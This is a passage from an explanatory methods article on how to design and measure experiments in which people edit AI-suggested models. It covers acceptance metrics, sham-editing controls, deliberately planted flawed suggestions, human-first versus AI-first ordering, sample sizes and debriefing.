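| 2:40 | The program suggests raising the education threshold to 13 | 1,490 |
| 2:48 | The user rejects this and finalises the tree | 1,490 |

Five measures describe the session.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
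| Whole acceptance | Share of suggestions the user took exactly as proposed | 1 of 2 |
| Surviving share | Share of an accepted suggestion's changes that remain in the final model | 2 of 4 |
| Edits after acceptance | Number of changes the user made to accepted material | 2 |
| Time before accepting | Time between the suggestion's appearance and its acceptance | 45 seconds |
| Effect of each edit | Change in held-out accuracy caused by the edit | +0.8 and −0.3 points |

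The first suggestion counts as fully accepted, although the user later changed half of it. The share that survived depends on how researchers count partly kept changes, and they should set that rule in advance. The hours threshold ended up halfway between the old and suggested values, so counting it as half a change would raise the surviving share from 2 of 4 to 2.5 of 4.

An edit's effect can depend on the order of the edits. If the user had moved the threshold first, the tree might have lost two correct predictions instead of six, and removing the age question would then have gained 12 instead of 16, for the same total gain of ten. Averaging over both orders gives a gain of 14 for the age edit and a loss of four for the threshold edit. If the program retrains after an edit, researchers also need to rerun it without that edit, which nobody did for participant C15 in the CoExplain experiment.

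Even the total gain of ten is weak evidence that the edits improved the model. Suppose the two edits together changed 60 predictions, 35 for the better and 25 for the worse. If each change was equally likely to help or harm, the two counts would typically differ by about √60, or roughly eight, by chance alone. Researchers can see what a user did from a single session, but they need many sessions to show that users improve models.

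### Five comparison groups

To find out whether the edits helped, researchers need to know how the model would have turned out without them. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Group | What happens | Held-out accuracy | Feeling of control, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The program builds the tree without a user | 76% | |
| Person alone | Users write a tree without suggestions | 66% | 5.4 |
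| Accept or reject only | Users take or leave each suggestion whole | 77% | 4.3 |
| Full editing | Users can change any part of the tree | 73% | 5.7 |
| Sham editing | The screen shows users' choices and edits, but the program ignores them | 76% | 5.6 |

A study with only the "person alone" and "full editing" groups would report that the tool raised accuracy by seven points. The AI alone would have scored three points higher than users with full editing. Users chose well between suggestions, which added a point, but being able to edit lowered accuracy by four. This can happen if a typical user's edits correct two of the AI's errors in every 100 cases and introduce five new ones, though she still ends up with a better tree than she could have written herself.

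In experiments, people working with AI often do better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. It calls beating the unaided person "human augmentation" and beating both the person and the AI "human-AI synergy".

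The 2026 averages cover very different tasks, and probably few of the 420 papers concern model building. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Comparing a team with the better of two measured averages also puts the team at a slight disadvantage, because chance may have raised the better average. With 30 people in each group and no real difference between the groups, chance would raise it by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little to explain the whole deficit.

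The choice of test data can also reverse the ranking, as it did in the CoExplain experiment. Before seeing any results, researchers should therefore choose test data from the population where the model will be used.

The sham group's edits are ignored, so the finished model is as accurate as the AI alone, and the group is mainly useful for explaining people's ratings. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, describe two comparisons. Comparing a sham with an ordinary system shows whether belief alone has an effect, and comparing it with the working system shows whether the real function adds anything. Their literature search found only four studies that made the second comparison. Researchers can also apply the ignored edits after the session to see how the model would have changed.

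A sham control works only if participants believe it is real. In the 2026 face-detection experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants told that the program was learning gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that it correctly used their feedback. The scale's midpoint was 4 and the standard deviation was 1.56, so many of them must have been neutral or doubtful. If the model is a readable tree, a user may also notice a prediction that contradicts her edit. Hiding individual predictions would prevent this, but it would also remove information that users normally have.

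### Planted flaws and written reasons

To calculate selective acceptance, researchers have to know which suggestions are flawed, which they can do by planting the flaws themselves. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) did this in *Think Before You Accept* with writing suggestions in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggestions for each proposal, one sound and one flawed on each of four subjects.

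| Subject | Planted flaw |
|---|---|
| Theory | An invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | An irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | A logically wrong interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | A structure unsuited to a proposal |

Because the suggestions were paired this way, students couldn't do well just by accepting everything on one subject. One of the researchers checked 152 of the generated suggestions, and 147 were as intended. The five exceptions were all among the 76 supposedly sound ones, so rejecting a "sound" suggestion was occasionally reasonable.

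Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and another 65 to do the same and give a brief written reason for each decision. One student in the second group didn't finish.

| | Without reasons | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Selective acceptance (calculated) | 16 points | 45 points |
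| Acceptance rate (calculated) | 73% | 64% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 | 10 of 64 |

Students rejected many more flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, whereas the overall acceptance rate would suggest only that they had become a little more sceptical. The difference in how the two groups treated sound and flawed suggestions was highly significant, but the drop in the number of students who accepted everything narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

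This is strong evidence that requiring reasons helped these students choose, but it doesn't show why. Writing a reason takes time, and being asked for one may hint that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that does an equal amount of writing unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. Their timings also show that researchers can't compare time before accepting across different interfaces. Students who accepted everything and wrote reasons took a median of 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who wrote none (121 seconds).

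Some students rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be false. The others might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

A third group of 66 students could accept all suggestions, reject all, or accept some, much as in commercial writing assistants. Because of a configuration error, those who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion, so Tao and colleagues analysed only the initial choice. Of the 62 who finished, 20 accepted everything, almost the same share as in the group that decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons. The researchers conclude that separate decisions don't by themselves make people more critical.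 This conclusion is slightly too strong, because selective acceptance can't be calculated for the third group, and its more selective members may have chosen better or worse.

### Adapting the design to model building

An expert can recognise a fictitious reference by reading it, but a flawed change to a model may look sensible. A sound change may also look odd, such as treating the word "problems" as a sign of a positive product review. Researchers should therefore test every planted suggestion on a large sample from the target distribution. They should also include sound suggestions that look odd and flawed ones that look plausible. Otherwise, they will measure only whether users prefer changes that look right.

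The displayed score can make users like a flawed question, such as the one in the first section about whether a person is exactly 51. A study that showed no score would miss the users who accept such a question because the score went up.

Whether a suggestion is sound also depends on the tree. Adding a question about age may help one tree but do nothing for another that already includes it. Researchers can make users easier to compare by giving everyone the same tree for the planted suggestions, or stay closer to normal use by letting people work on their own trees and scoring each suggestion as it appears.

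Participants in the writing trial could only accept or reject, so the trial can't measure partial editing. If participants can edit fully, researchers can compare the share of sound changes that survive with the share of flawed ones. If 80% of the sound changes and 30% of the flawed changes remain in the final tree, the difference is 50 percentage points, regardless of the number of clicks. The final tree should also be tested on held-out data. Tao and colleagues didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better.

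Half of the suggestions in the trial were flawed, which Tao and colleagues consider far more than students would normally see. People may be less alert when flaws are rare, but testing this takes many more suggestions. If 5% were flawed, a user would have to review 80 suggestions to see four flawed ones.

### Who starts

In an AI-first design, the user begins with the program's model, while in a human-first design the user writes a model before seeing any suggestion. CoExplain's users started with their own trees, and GAM Changer's users started with a learned model. Neither study compared the two orders. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own judgement first.

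A human-first design records what the user thought before the program could influence it. In the first section, a user who would have chosen a threshold of 45 hours saw 36 and settled on 38. Researchers who know the first value can calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final value − first value) / (suggested value − first value) = (38 − 45) / (36 − 45) ≈ 0.78

The weight a user gives to a program's suggestion is 0 if she keeps her own value and 1 if she adopts the program's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates before and after seeing an AI's, and their average weight was 0.51. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so improved their own. A weight near 0.5 is sensible when the two estimates are equally good, because it averages them.

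Researchers can also ask how sure users are of their first answer. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covered 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person initially disagreed with an AI. They adopted its answer in 81.8% of the cases where they were least confident and 35.9% of those where they were most confident. A model-building study could record users' confidence in their first choice of each threshold.

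Writing a first version may also change what people do next. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research in which people who decided first relied less on wrong recommendations, but experts also relied less on an AI more accurate than they were.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw an AI's judgements immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings that experts were least likely to disagree about, the AI-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). The human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's.

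The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%, and this cutoff let Fogliato and colleagues estimate the influence of the mark itself.

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported by the AI-first group | Reported by the human-first group |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59%, no mark | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, marked | 48% | 40% |

The human-first group rarely revised its diagnoses, so most of its 15-point rise probably reflects what was visible in the X-rays. The AI-first group's rise was 28 points, which suggests that seeing the mark early added about 13 points. A model-building tool could test this the same way by labelling suggestions "recommended" when their expected gain exceeds a fixed threshold, then comparing suggestions just above and just below it.

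The overall accuracy figures warrant more caution. The AI scored 94%, the AI-first group 91% and the human-first group 90%, but only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who never reported anything would have scored 93%. The AI missed 18% of the findings that were present, slightly more than either group, but raised fewer false alarms. Which did best depends on how much worse a missed finding is than a false alarm. The study was also too small to detect modest differences in accuracy.

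### Experts, students and repeated use

Laypeople took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, and experts in only two. Students are easier to recruit than experts, but they may lack the outside knowledge that makes an edit valuable. In the writing trial, some students noticed the invented theory because they already knew the research on learning.

A study with both students and experts could plant flaws that take different kinds of knowledge to detect. A cardiologist might reject an implausible threshold for heart rate but accept a question that fits only five training records, while a statistics student might do the opposite. Calculating selective acceptance separately for each type of flaw would show which flaws each group's knowledge helped it reject, whereas a single average could make the two groups look equally good.

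Most experiments also consist of a single session, and Raees and Papangelis note that there is little research on how reliance develops over time. After a month, users may have learned which suggestions to distrust, or they may have begun to accept them out of habit. Testing this would take several sessions, each with the same proportion of planted flaws but different flaws. If users have to write reasons, a final session without this requirement would show whether they continue to check more carefully.

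### How much 14 people can show

The CoExplain experiment had about 14 people in each group. Suppose a similar study shows everyone 20 suggestions, and selective acceptance varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups of *n* people is:

standard error = 25 × √(2/*n*)

| People per group | Margin of error (95%) | Difference the study would detect 80% of the time |
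|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±19 points | 28 points |
| 65 | ±9 points | 12 points |
| 100 | ±7 points | 10 points |

With 14 people per group, a study would usually miss a real improvement of ten points. A small study that finds a significant difference will also tend to exaggerate it, because only large differences reach significance. Having each person build three trees makes the individual scores more precise, but it isn't equivalent to testing 42 people, since a person who accepts everything once will probably do so again. Groups of 14 are still large enough to reveal faults in the interface and to estimate the variation for planning a larger study.

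### Debriefing

People in a sham group may leave believing that they trained a program, and may trust similar controls in future. After the last rating, researchers should tell them that the program ignored their edits, explain why the deception was necessary, and let them withdraw their data. Before this debriefing, researchers should ask participants whether they believed that their edits had an effect, because many may later claim to have suspected the truth.

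Participants in studies with planted flaws should be told afterward which suggestions were wrong. Otherwise, a student who accepted an invented theory could cite it in another course, and an analyst could reuse a harmful threshold at work. If a study has several sessions or recruits from a single class, the debriefing has to wait until everyone has finished, or the first participants may warn the others.

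### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Suitable design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can users tell sound suggestions from flawed ones? | Planted flaws, with both acceptance rates reported | Whether the finished model is better |
| Do users improve on the program? | Full editing compared with the AI alone, on target data | Which edits helped |
| Which edits helped? | Logs, with the program rerun without each edit | Whether other users would make the same edits |
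| Does editing add anything to choosing? | Full editing compared with accept or reject only | Whether either beats the AI alone |
| Do suggestions help users build a model? | Full editing compared with the person alone | Whether the AI needed the user |
| Do people feel in control only when their edits work? | Sham editing compared with full editing | Whether working edits improve the model |
| Does a suggestion pull users towards its values? | Human-first, with the first values recorded | What users would do if the program started |
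| Does it matter who starts? | Random assignment to AI-first or human-first | Whether the effect lasts |
| Do users become more or less careful? | Several sessions with new planted flaws | What happens when flaws are much rarer |
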